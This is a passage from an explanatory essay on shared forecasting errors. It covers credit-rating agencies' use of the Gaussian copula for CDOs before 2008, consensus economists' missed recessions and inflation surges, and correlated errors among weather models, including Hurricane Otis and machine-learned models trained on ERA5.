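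According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006, and in 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate report, records that on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs.

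Losses on CDOs of asset-backed securities came to $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. These failures were correlated because all four firms had held or insured securities whose ratings shared the same faults. The downgrades also caused correlated selling, because investors who could not hold junk had to sell when a security lost its investment grade, much as a trader sells on reaching a VaR limit. Senate investigators called the mass downgrades the "immediate trigger" of the crisis, perhaps more than any other single event (Insurance Journal, 2011). The downgrades may explain the timing of the crisis, but the mortgages were already failing, and earlier downgrades would also have forced sales.

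### Model error or bad incentives?

*Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon's 2009 article in *Wired*, made Li's formula famous as the cause of the crisis and claimed that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people in and around the market and reached a different conclusion. Five of the modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, and the fifth admitted that it understated extreme events. One called it "fundamentally flawed" and said it was not really a model.

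Private doubts about the Gaussian copula were widespread among banks' modellers, but they kept using it because everyone else did. A trader's bonus depended on recording the expected profit from a ten-year deal on the first day, and accountants would accept that figure only if it came from a standard model. Each month a data service called Totem asked banks to price the same hypothetical collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and showed them how far their prices were from the average. A trader with a better model could lose money for years while the rest of the market kept using the old one. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because its competitors had.

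A small crisis occurred in May 2005 despite existing doubts about the Gaussian copula. Many hedge funds had made similar trades between CDO tranches that would lose money if investors became more worried about individual companies than about the whole economy. When S&P cut General Motors and Ford to junk, one large fund reportedly closed its position. That moved prices against the other funds, which then tried to close their positions too. On some days, no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices. Several funds and some banks lost heavily, although traders knew that their hedges protected them only if nothing else changed.

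The investment-bank departments that used the Gaussian copula most intensively traded CDOs of corporate debt. They sometimes lost around $1 billion, which a global bank could survive. The catastrophic losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities. Most banks did little modelling of these and relied on the rating agencies. If the formula itself had been the main cause, losses should have been at least as bad where banks used it most.

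Li's own contribution mattered even less. Fitch kept using a single-period model, and S&P adopted Li's approach only in December 2005. All three agencies used versions of the Gaussian copula, but they would have had the same problem without Li's paper, because the earlier models used the same joint normal distribution.

The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. In their working paper, the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than a leading agency's model implied. Adjustments to the model's results were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and larger adjustments preceded more severe downgrades. The model's results were more accurate than the final ratings. This is strong evidence against blaming the model alone, although it does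 not show that the model's results were accurate enough to rely on.

The formula shows roughly how much each error could matter. The calculations below start from the earlier pool, with p = 5%, ρ = 0.05 and a senior tranche that bears losses above 20%.

| Change to the example | Chance that the senior tranche loses anything |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| Correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 2.3% |
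| Average default probability is 10% instead of 5% | 2.0% |
| Senior tranche is 12.1% larger, so it bears losses above 10.3% | 3.2% |
| All three changes | 37% |

Any one of these errors is enough to make a AAA rating badly wrong, and together they are far worse. The example doesn't show which error was largest in practice. But by August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 was trading at about 5 cents on the dollar. With losses of that size, CDOs built from such tranches would have failed under almost any copula. This suggests that a large part of the problem was default probabilities that were far too low.

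The most common explanation for why the agencies made or tolerated these errors is that issuers, not investors, pay for ratings. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. According to a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. One agency analyst wrote in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, as one would expect if they were competing for fees.

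Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for ratings of ordinary bonds, and those ratings did not collapse in the same way. In structured finance, an arranger can redesign a CDO until it just qualifies for the desired rating, whereas a car manufacturer cannot easily change its business to do the same. There was also so little history of subprime defaults that an optimistic assumption was hard to disprove. A committee of central bankers seems to have missed these differences in 2005, when it concluded that the conflict of interest was no worse in structured finance and that agencies would protect their reputations.

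Arrangers could also exploit the models without help from the agencies. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still support a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean high risk, so the programs tended to pick assets whose risks the rating models missed. Demand for such assets also displaced traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying mortgages carefully. A widely used model can therefore become less accurate because people choose what to submit to it.

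On balance, the Gaussian copula deserves a modest share of the blame. It made a difficult problem look like choosing a single number, and it understated the risk of extreme joint losses. But the agencies made larger errors in estimating mortgage defaults and in treating mortgage securities as if they were separate companies. Incentives help explain why the agencies did not correct these errors, and rules that relied on ratings spread the consequences across the financial system.

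### Less reliance on ratings

Lawmakers concentrated on those rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other measures of creditworthiness. In the same year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called on regulators and investors to stop relying on ratings mechanically. The European Union began to register and supervise the rating agencies. These changes should reduce the number of institutions that must sell after the same downgrade. They do less to keep institutions from sharing the same errors, since small investors without their own analysts may still have little else to rely on, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

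Coval and colleagues proposed changing the forecasts themselves to allow for uncertainty about the inputs. In the earlier example, suppose an agency considers correlations of 0.05 and 0.2 equally likely. The senior tranche's chance of loss is then the average of 0.01% and 2.3%, or about 1.2%, which is far too high for AAA. Agencies that worked this way would have approved far fewer AAA securities and earned less from them.

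Banks kept using the Gaussian copula after the crisis, but modified it to assume that lenders recover less from defaults when the economy is weak. This change let the model match market prices on most days. *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling* (Li, 2023), a set of slides uploaded that year, still described a Gaussian copula with a single correlation as current market practice.

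## Consensus forecasts that missed recessions, 1990 to 2026

Economists who forecast growth and inflation tend to miss the same recessions, even though their methods vary more than those of the rating agencies, which all used versions of one formula. Some forecasters use large models of the whole economy, others use simple statistical rules, and nearly all adjust the results by judgement.

Much of the evidence comes from consensus forecasts, which average many forecasters' predictions, whether or not they agree. Consensus Economics, a London firm, collects growth forecasts for this year and next from panels of economists in dozens of countries, usually every month. Each calendar year is therefore forecast up to 24 times, from January of the previous year to December of the year itself. Companies and governments use these averages for planning, and central banks compare their own forecasts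 with them. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review requested by the Bank, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke notes that individual forecasters have found it very hard to beat the consensus consistently.

### Five recessions out of 153

Loungani (2001) studied consensus growth forecasts for many rich and developing countries from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Official forecasters such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank produced forecasts very similar to the consensus.

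An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as any calendar year in which a country's output fell, and counted it as forecast if the consensus growth forecast was below zero. Recessions occurred in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
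|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The test is strict, because a forecast of 0.5% growth counts as a miss even if forecasters had cut it from 3% over the previous six months. Between April and October of the year before the recession, they lowered the forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but seldom by enough to predict a recession.

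The IMF did no better than the consensus, forecasting six of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the consensus. By the formula for the effective number of models, the two forecasts together were equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent ones, so a finance ministry that checked one against the other learned very little.

Excessive optimism may also do harm. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries where the IMF's past growth forecasts had been too high, perhaps because people had borrowed in expectation of growth that didn't happen.

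The 153 recessions were not all independent. Forty of the 63 countries were in recession in 2009, and a single mistake about the world economy could account for most of those misses. But the consensus also missed the earlier recessions, forecasting none of the 70 before 2008 by April of the year before. It did slightly better from 2008 onwards, forecasting five of 83, although many of the later recessions were further years of a slump already under way, as in Greece, and should have been easier to predict.

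### Two misses and a false alarm

In January 2008, the consensus forecast was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009. It shrank by 2.8%, so the forecast was wrong by nearly six percentage points. Forecasters lowered their estimate gradually over the next two years and reached the right figure only as 2009 ended. Some warning signs were already public in January 2008, since downgrades of mortgage securities had begun in 2007, but forecasters did not foresee how the mortgage losses would affect the wider economy.

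The next big shared error was in inflation forecasts. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above forecasts from mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Bernanke compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and the consensus. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of an error, for inflation forecasts made one year ahead.

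| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 points | 4.60 points |
| Consensus forecast for the UK | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

Every forecaster's typical error more than tripled. The correlation between the Bank of England's errors and those of the UK consensus was 0.97. Much of that correlation must come from the surge, which nearly everyone underestimated, so it is a poor guide to how alike the forecasters are in quieter years. The Bank and outside forecasters did sometimes disagree. In 2020, the Bank overestimated UK growth for 2021 while outside forecasters underestimated it, because they expected different speeds of recovery from the pandemic.

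Forecasters can also agree on a recession that does not come. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022 to bring inflation down, and many economists concluded that a recession would follow. In *The Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economists, the average probability of a US recession within twelve months rose from 13% in April 2021 to 28% a year later (PYMNTS, *Economists Increase Chances of Recession to 28%*). By October 2022 it was 63%. The same economists expected output to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023 and employers to cut jobs, according to NAM's *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*, a summary by a manufacturers' association. In a separate survey of business economists that month, more than half expected a recession within a year and another 11% thought one had already begun (CBS News, *US Likely To Enter A Recession Within 12 Months,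 Economists Say* (2022)).

The predicted recession did not happen. US output grew in every quarter of 2023, and by more than 2% over the year. The 63% forecast therefore had an error of +0.63. This one miss is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since events with a 63% probability should fail to happen more than a third of the time. The growth forecasts are stronger evidence, because they were too low by more than two percentage points.

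A shared assumption that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates too far probably contributed to the error. *The October 2022 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2022) quotes the newspaper's finding that 58.9% of the economists expected this, up from 45.6% in July. The Bank of England made a similar error in November 2022, when it forecast a long, mild recession that did not occur. It did so partly because of assumptions it took from outside, such as the path of interest rates that financial markets expected.

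### The record up to November 2026

Economists have made no equally confident prediction of a US recession since. In October 2025, respondents to a quarterly poll put the chance of one by September 2026 at 39%, according to Bankrate's *The U.S. economy is slowing* (2025). No recession seems to have begun. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that the latest survey shows continued growth and a low probability of a fall in output. In early November, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a recession in 2026 at nearly zero, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026), but with less than eight weeks of the year left, those odds give almost no information about 2027.

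Oxford Economics, a consultancy, is more pessimistic than the consensus. It expects a "deep and painful" US recession after the present boom, according to Pringle (2026) in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*. If one begins in 2027, it will fit the usual pattern, in which the consensus misses a recession that a few dissenters predict.

In September 2025, 72% of chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected the world economy to weaken over the next year. The share fell to 53% in January 2026, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026), and rose to 89% in May. By September, 56% expected conditions to stay stable or improve (Gulf News' *WEF's Chief Economists expect global economy to stabilise*). Swings of this size suggest that most of the panel responded to the same news. They do not show who was wrong, because respondents gave only a direction and the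 panel's membership may have changed.

### Why forecasters miss together

Forecasters miss recessions partly because recessions are rare. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 3% in a recession. With a 12% chance of recession, the average outcome is growth of 2.3%, which is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. If bad news raises the chance to 40%, the best forecast by that measure is still growth of 0.6%. It falls below zero only when a recession becomes more likely than not. At the recession rate An and colleagues found, that requires evidence about 7.5 times as common before recessions as before other years, and few economic indicators are that reliable a year ahead.

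A sensible forecaster might therefore miss almost every recession, and many early warnings will be wrong. Of the 13 recessions that the consensus forecast by April of the year before, eight did not happen. Forecasters are better at predicting recoveries, because a forecaster who always expects a return to normal will get most of them right while missing most recessions. Loungani (2002), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, found that forecasters predicted recoveries reasonably well in rich countries in the 1990s, mainly because most recessions there lasted under a year.

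The rarity of recessions does not fully explain why forecasters missed them. If forecasters had allowed properly for the chance of a recession, their forecasts would have been too high in some years and too low in others, with no tendency to drift over time. An and colleagues instead found that the average forecast for all years, good and bad, started too high and fell over the following 24 months. The 2009 crisis heavily affects that average, so the bias may be smaller in other periods.

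Forecasters can fail together without sharing a model, so similar models are a weaker explanation for shared errors than one might expect. The Bank of England compared its published forecasts with a survey of outside forecasters and with several alternatives, including a simple rule that extrapolates each series from its own past, a statistical model of several series together, and COMPASS, its main economic model, run without human judgement. All of them became less accurate after 2020, and none would have beaten the Bank's forecasts over the past decade. The central banks that Bernanke studied also use different kinds of model, and all of them missed the surge in inflation.

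Models with no equations in common may still share assumptions. The simple rule and COMPASS, for example, both tend to pull a forecast back towards normal. Many economists also believed that inflation expectations were "anchored", meaning households and companies would keep expecting low inflation even while prices rose quickly. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* argues that the Bank relied too much on this idea when it treated the surge in inflation as temporary. Bernanke recommended that the Bank's new models not assume anchored expectations.

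The effect of shared data is clearer. The Bank takes wholesale energy prices from market expectations instead of forecasting them. It estimates that the rise in energy prices after mid-2021 accounts for about half of the peak inflation error, and other global factors for most of the rest. Anyone who relied on the same market prices would have made much the same mistake, even with a perfect model of the British economy. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, fairly calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises, but companies and households that planned around them still relied on inaccurate figures.

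Forecasters also rely on the same official statistics, which statisticians often revise. The Bank's forecasts of growth and the labour market look more accurate against the first published figures than against later ones, so some errors may come from early data that every forecaster used. Other forecasters also read the published consensus, and language models learn from it.

Forecasters are also slow to revise their forecasts. If they used all available information, one revision would not help to predict the next. But An and colleagues found that when the consensus forecast for a given year changed between October and April, it tended to move again in the same direction by the following October, by 35% as much. The figure for the IMF's forecasts was 21%. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus described this habit as breaking news to ourselves slowly. The average forecast may also move gradually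 because forecasters learn of the same news at different times, even if each of them responds immediately.

This slowness probably explains only a small part of the early misses. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the average error fell from 5.9 points to 4.8. If forecasters had immediately revised their forecasts 35% further, the error would still have been about 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because the 35% comes from later forecasts. An and colleagues also found no clear evidence of slow revision in recession years, when forecasters revised much faster.

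Reputation is the hardest cause to test. Loungani's *How Clear is the Crystal Ball?* (2001) describes forecasters as "unable or unwilling" to call recessions. They might be unwilling because a false alarm would hurt their reputations more than missing a recession that everyone else missed too. But this would not explain why they also miss booms. An and colleagues found that even in December of a boom year, the consensus was about 1.5 points too low. A special fear of predicting recessions also doesn't fit 2022, when most economists predicted one.

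Forecasters may have herded, meaning they kept their forecasts close to those of others. That would fit both the misses and the false alarm, but so does the simpler explanation that everyone saw the same news. Individual forecasts could help to separate the two. Someone who privately expects 4% growth but publishes 3% to stay near a consensus of 2% will more often be too low than too high. If forecasts above the consensus are usually too low, and forecasts below it are usually too high, the forecasters are probably herding. Averages like those An and colleagues used cannot show this pattern. Herding among economists is plausible, but the evidence for shared information and rare, unexpected shocks is stronger.

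### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank of England for its forecast errors, which were about as large as those of other central banks, but he was more critical of its methods. Much of its software was out of date, and staff began each quarter's forecast with the previous one and made small changes. With this approach, they can be slow to notice that a model no longer fits the economy. David Stockton's 2012 review had already criticised the "serial persistence" of the Bank's errors, as Professional Adviser reported in *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*.

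Bernanke also proposed a test for groupthink. Groupthink may be to blame if the Bank's errors come from faults that it repeatedly fails to correct, but probably not if they come from events that nobody could predict, such as a jump in world energy prices. The Bank's own evaluation gives a mixed result. Energy and other global shocks can broadly explain the peak error of 2022, but not why the Bank's inflation and wage forecasts were repeatedly too low afterwards, or why it has overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

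The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. It said it would examine its errors more systematically, put less weight on a single central forecast and make more use of scenarios, which show what would happen under different assumptions. Its published forecast used to be the interest-rate committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a baseline that a majority of the committee considers reasonable.

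Scenarios could help with rare events. A committee that sees a 30% chance of recession would normally publish a forecast of growth, but it can now also show what a recession would look like and prepare for it. Scenarios don't make the Bank's errors less similar to those of other forecasters. Bernanke's advice to seek a broad range of outside views comes closer to doing that, but outside economists made almost the same inflation errors as the Bank. The Bank may learn more from the companies its regional agents visit, since they set the prices that economists are trying to predict.

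## Weather forecasting on a few global models, 1992 to 2026

National weather services, energy traders and phone apps all draw on a few global models, which simulate the whole atmosphere and cost too much for most institutions to build. Weather forecasters share models more openly than economists do. They can also check a forecast of Saturday's temperature on Saturday, while economists may wait ten years for the next recession to test their forecasts.

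### From observations to a local forecast

A forecast begins with observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so weather centres combine them with a recent short-range forecast, the "first guess". This step is data assimilation. For a single temperature, the calculation is

starting value = first guess + w × (observation − first guess)

where w is the error variance of the first guess divided by the sum of the error variances of the first guess and the observation. If the first guess is 10°C, a thermometer reads 12°C, and the first guess has four times the thermometer's error variance, then w is 0.8 and the starting value is 11.6°C. Weather centres do this for millions of values together, so an observation in one place also corrects the estimate nearby. Where nothing corrects the first guess, the model's earlier errors stay in.

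The result is the analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Starting from the analysis, a global model then applies the equations for air motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. In *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2012), Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues used the output of nine centres that run such models: the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many governments fund jointly, and the national services of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

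Other forecasters build on these models. Some run a finer regional model inside a global one, some correct the global forecast for local hills and coasts, and some resell it. Several US hurricane models are related to the American global model, the GFS, and all ten of the machine-learned models in a 2026 comparison started from ECMWF data. The total number of products that use each global model is hard to count because firms that resell forecasts need not disclose their sources.

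### One model many times, or several models

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in the estimate of its starting state can lead to a very different forecast within days. Since the early 1990s, weather centres have allowed for this with single-model ensembles, in which they run one model many times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. The further apart the runs spread, the less reliable the forecast is likely to be.

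Every run in a single-model ensemble has that model's faults. Suppose the runs typically differ from their average by 2°C, while that average typically misses the actual temperature by 2.5°C. In a sound ensemble, the two figures would be about equal. The excess error, √(2.5² − 2²) = 1.5°C, is common to all the runs. More runs won't reduce it, but a multi-model ensemble might if the models have different faults.

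Hagedorn and colleagues tested this on TIGGE, an archive of global ensemble forecasts, mainly for the winter of 2008–09. The results below are for temperature near the ground across the Northern Hemisphere.

| Forecast | Accuracy compared with ECMWF's ensemble alone |
|---|---|
| All nine ensembles together | Better for the first two or three days, then no different |
| The four best (ECMWF, Canada, UK, US) | Better |
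| The same four without ECMWF | About the same |
| ECMWF's ensemble, corrected for its past errors | Better, and at least as good as the four together |

Adding five weaker ensembles to the best four made the forecast worse. Every run had equal weight, so they also cut ECMWF's share of the total weight from 44% to 21%. Better weights might have improved the nine-model forecast, although Hagedorn and colleagues note that earlier attempts to improve on equal weights had mixed results.

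To correct its ensemble, ECMWF reran a smaller version of it every week for the same date in each of the previous 18 years. Researchers could then see where the model was usually too warm or too cold and how often its range of forecasts was too narrow. These reruns added about 13% to the computing the ensemble required. The other centres had no such reruns, so the test doesn't show how well four fully corrected ensembles would have done together.

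Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit of a multi-model ensemble came from cancelling biases and widening forecasts that were too narrow, and a centre can do both for its own model with a good record of its past errors. For the large-scale pressure pattern, where ECMWF's ensemble was already nearly unbiased and about as wide as it should be, neither combining models nor correcting for past errors helped much. Using several models still helps when one predicts an outcome that the others miss entirely, but such cases barely affect average scores.

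### When European forecasts fail together

Occasionally, forecasts for Europe suddenly become very poor. Meteorologists call these events busts. *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell 2012), a study by a team at ECMWF, defines a bust by two measures of a six-day forecast. Both use the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up, because a map of this height shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. In a bust, the typical error exceeds 60 metres, and the correlation between the forecast and actual maps of departures from normal is below 40%.

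That correlation is usually around 80%. For forecasts that started around 10 April 2011, it fell sharply at all five centres that Rodwell's team compared: ECMWF and the weather services of Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. A user comparing the centres would have found no reliable alternative, although the UK Met Office's forecasts recovered first.

*A case study of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) describes how the team then swapped the starting states of two models. The Met Office model reproduced ECMWF's larger errors when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and ECMWF's model made the Met Office's smaller errors when it started from the Met Office analysis. In this case the starting state mattered more than the model, even though the two models solve different versions of the equations on different grids.

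The forecast error seems to have begun over North America, where a trough of low pressure lay over the Rocky Mountains, with warm, moist air and clusters of thunderstorms to its east. Such storms slow the trough, so a small error in the forecast of either can grow as it crosses the Atlantic. In a separate set of 84 such situations, forecast errors over western Europe six days later were about 30% larger than usual.

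These storms are also hard to observe. Airliners avoid them, cloud makes many satellite readings unusable, and weather balloons are too far apart to show their structure. ECMWF's first guess for rainfall in such storms could be wrong by more than half. Other centres use largely the same observations, so their data probably had the same gaps, even though each centre produced its own analysis.

One case can't prove this, because almost any change to an unusually bad forecast is likely to improve it by chance. For example, the bust became less than half as severe when Rodwell's team removed every observation over land from a single round of assimilation, but probably not because the observations were harmful. Part of the correlation must also come from weather that was hard for anyone to predict. ECMWF's ensemble runs differed more than usual around 10 April, and one of them scored as well as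 the Met Office forecast, so users who looked at the whole ensemble had some warning.

### Hurricane Otis, October 2023

On the afternoon of 23 October 2023, the US National Hurricane Center (2023) forecast that Otis, then a tropical storm off southern Mexico, would have winds of 60 knots early on 25 October. The actual winds at that time were about 145 knots. Otis struck Acapulco as a category 5 hurricane, the highest category. *Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024), the centre's report on the storm, reports at least 52 deaths and $12–16 billion in damage.

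Their report gives the average error of each model's forecasts. Here are the figures for forecasts made 48 hours ahead.

| Forecast | Error in position, nautical miles | Error in wind speed, knots |
|---|---|---|
| GFS (US global model) | 241 | 63 |
| HAFS-A (US hurricane model) | 188 | 65 |
| HAFS-B (US hurricane model) | 167 | 59 |
| ECMWF | 63 | 57 |
| Average of several models | 149 | 56 |
| Official forecast | 136 | 52 |
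| Simple rule based on past storms and the current trend | 87 | 30 |
| Official forecast, average for 2018–22 | 56 | 13 |

The errors in position show the value of an independent model. The GFS forecast a weak storm that stayed far out at sea, and the two HAFS models, which are related to it, also had large errors. ECMWF's model did much better. The average of several models was less accurate than ECMWF alone because it included models with similar errors. But forecasters could not have known in advance that ECMWF would be right.

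All the models badly underestimated Otis's wind speed, so averaging their forecasts hardly reduced the error. Some global models predicted that Otis would die out, because they forecast dry air and a stronger change of wind with height, which tends to tear storms apart. The wind change turned out weaker than forecast, and the water was 1–2°C warmer than normal. Otis was also small and far from most instruments. On 24 October, the usual satellite methods estimated its winds at 60–90 knots, while an aircraft's measurements indicated about 100.

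That aircraft gave forecasters their first clear evidence that every model was wrong. At 2 pm, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Tropical Cyclone Update* (2023) raised the estimated wind speed, and at 7 pm its *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023) predicted category 5. Otis came ashore less than seven hours later. Acapulco had been under a hurricane warning since early that morning, but a category 4 or 5 hurricane has very different effects from an ordinary one, as the centre's director told Axios in *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023).

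### Why these errors rarely spread

Shared errors in weather forecasts seldom build up into a wider failure as the errors in credit ratings did, although the damage from Hurricane Otis in Acapulco was severe. The most basic reason is that a weather forecast, unlike a bank's risk model, cannot change what it predicts. A new forecast also replaces the old one within hours, so few users remain committed to a bad forecast for long.

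Frequent scoring also helps, because a centre that gets results every day can find a fault and test a repair far sooner than a rating agency that waits for a housing crash. ECMWF's busts fell from around 70 a year in 1990 to around five in 2011. When researchers applied a fixed 2006 version of ECMWF's system to the same years, the number fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from better models and data assimilation rather than easier weather or better observations. However, *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) confirms that busts still occur.

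Forecasting centres also publish the uncertainty in their forecasts and document their failures. ECMWF's case study of the April 2011 forecast bust is public, as is the report on Hurricane Otis, which lists the errors in the official forecasts beside those of the models. Before 2008, by contrast, investors had few public records of how well ratings of mortgage CDOs had performed.

Human forecasters add a further check, but the evidence from Otis suggests it is a modest one. The official wind forecast was slightly better than almost all the models it drew on, but it was still off by 52 knots two days ahead. The forecasters helped mainly by abandoning the models once the aircraft's data arrived, which they could not have done without the flight.

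All these safeguards work best for common weather. A model that predicts ordinary days well will have a good average score even if it misses every storm like Otis, because such storms are too rare to change the average much.

### Machine-learned models with the same teacher

Since about 2022, researchers have built weather models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. ECMWF began running its own, the AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that the AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, and uses about a thousandth of the energy. *FastNet* (2025) describes machine-learned models as an established part of many national weather services' plans.

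Institutions that could never afford a global physics-based model can now run a machine-learned one. Most of the learned models train on the same dataset, ERA5, which is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, so forecasting may be less diverse than the number of models suggests. ECMWF made ERA5 by data assimilation with a physics-based model, which makes the learned models indirectly products of physics-based ones, as *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out. The AIFS, for example, trained on ERA5 for 1979–2018 and then on ECMWF's more recent analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025).

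Most learned models also need someone else's analysis to start from. *HealDA* (2026) makes this point about GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, GenCast and other leading models from different developers. If several services start different learned models from one ECMWF analysis, an error like the one in April 2011 could enter all of their forecasts.

*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) uses ERA5 both to start the forecasts and to check them. Such a test can't detect an error in ERA5 itself, so comparisons with weather stations are more convincing.

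### How similar are their errors?

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten learned models with very different designs from 30 starting dates. About half of the variance in the models' errors was common to all ten after one day, and about 60% after five days. Ten models with this much shared error are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of models. The researchers conclude that a model's training matters more than its architecture, which would help explain why models with different designs made such similar errors.

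As with the coin tosses, a figure of 50% or 60% can arise without a shared defect in the models. The runs of a perfect ensemble would have an error correlation of 0.5. Each run and the actual weather would be equally likely outcomes, so half of the variance in each run's error would come from the actual weather, which is the same for every run. The ten models also started from identical ERA5 data, so they shared any error in it. Forecasts that start from different centres' analyses might be less alike.

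Garg and colleagues left out physics-based models, so their study can't show whether a learned model adds independent information to a traditional one. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, which compares temperature forecasts with observations at British weather stations from November 2024 to January 2025. The Met Office's detailed UK ensemble beat the AIFS ensemble up to four days ahead, and the AIFS was better at five days. A blend that gave 80% of the weight to the better ensemble and 20% to the other was more accurate than either at every range.

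Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also found that combining the UK ensemble with either of ECMWF's ensembles, the AIFS or the IFS, worked better than combining ECMWF's two. They attribute this to the ECMWF pair's lack of diversity, even though the AIFS learns from data and the IFS solves equations. If they are right, two models of the same type from different centres could be more independent than two of different types from one centre.

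The comparison isn't quite fair to the ECMWF pair. The UK ensemble has a much finer grid and was the most accurate of the three at short range, so blends that included it had an advantage regardless of how diverse they were. The researchers also received both ECMWF ensembles on the same coarse grid, and both had the same simple altitude correction, which would have made their errors more alike.

In a physics-based model, tiny errors in small-scale weather grow quickly and spread to larger scales. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) finds that learned models lack this rapid growth because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes. This may be one reason they are so accurate. It also means that the forecasts in an ensemble made only by varying a learned model's starting state would probably differ too little, making all its users overconfident at the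 same time.

### Weather with no precedent

Shared training data would matter most if every learned model failed on weather unlike anything in ERA5. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), researchers in the first global study of record-breaking extremes concluded that the structure of learned models limits how well they can extrapolate beyond past weather. Garg and colleagues also derive a result under which all such models underestimate records, and do so by more when the old record is broken by a wider margin. They report the same pattern in their ten models for events such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

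However, part of the failure comes from asking for a single number, as with recession forecasts. Suppose a city's record high is 42°C, and there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's high will be 38°C and a 20% chance that it will be 44°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 39.2°C, well below the record. An ensemble could show the 44°C outcome in a fifth of its runs.

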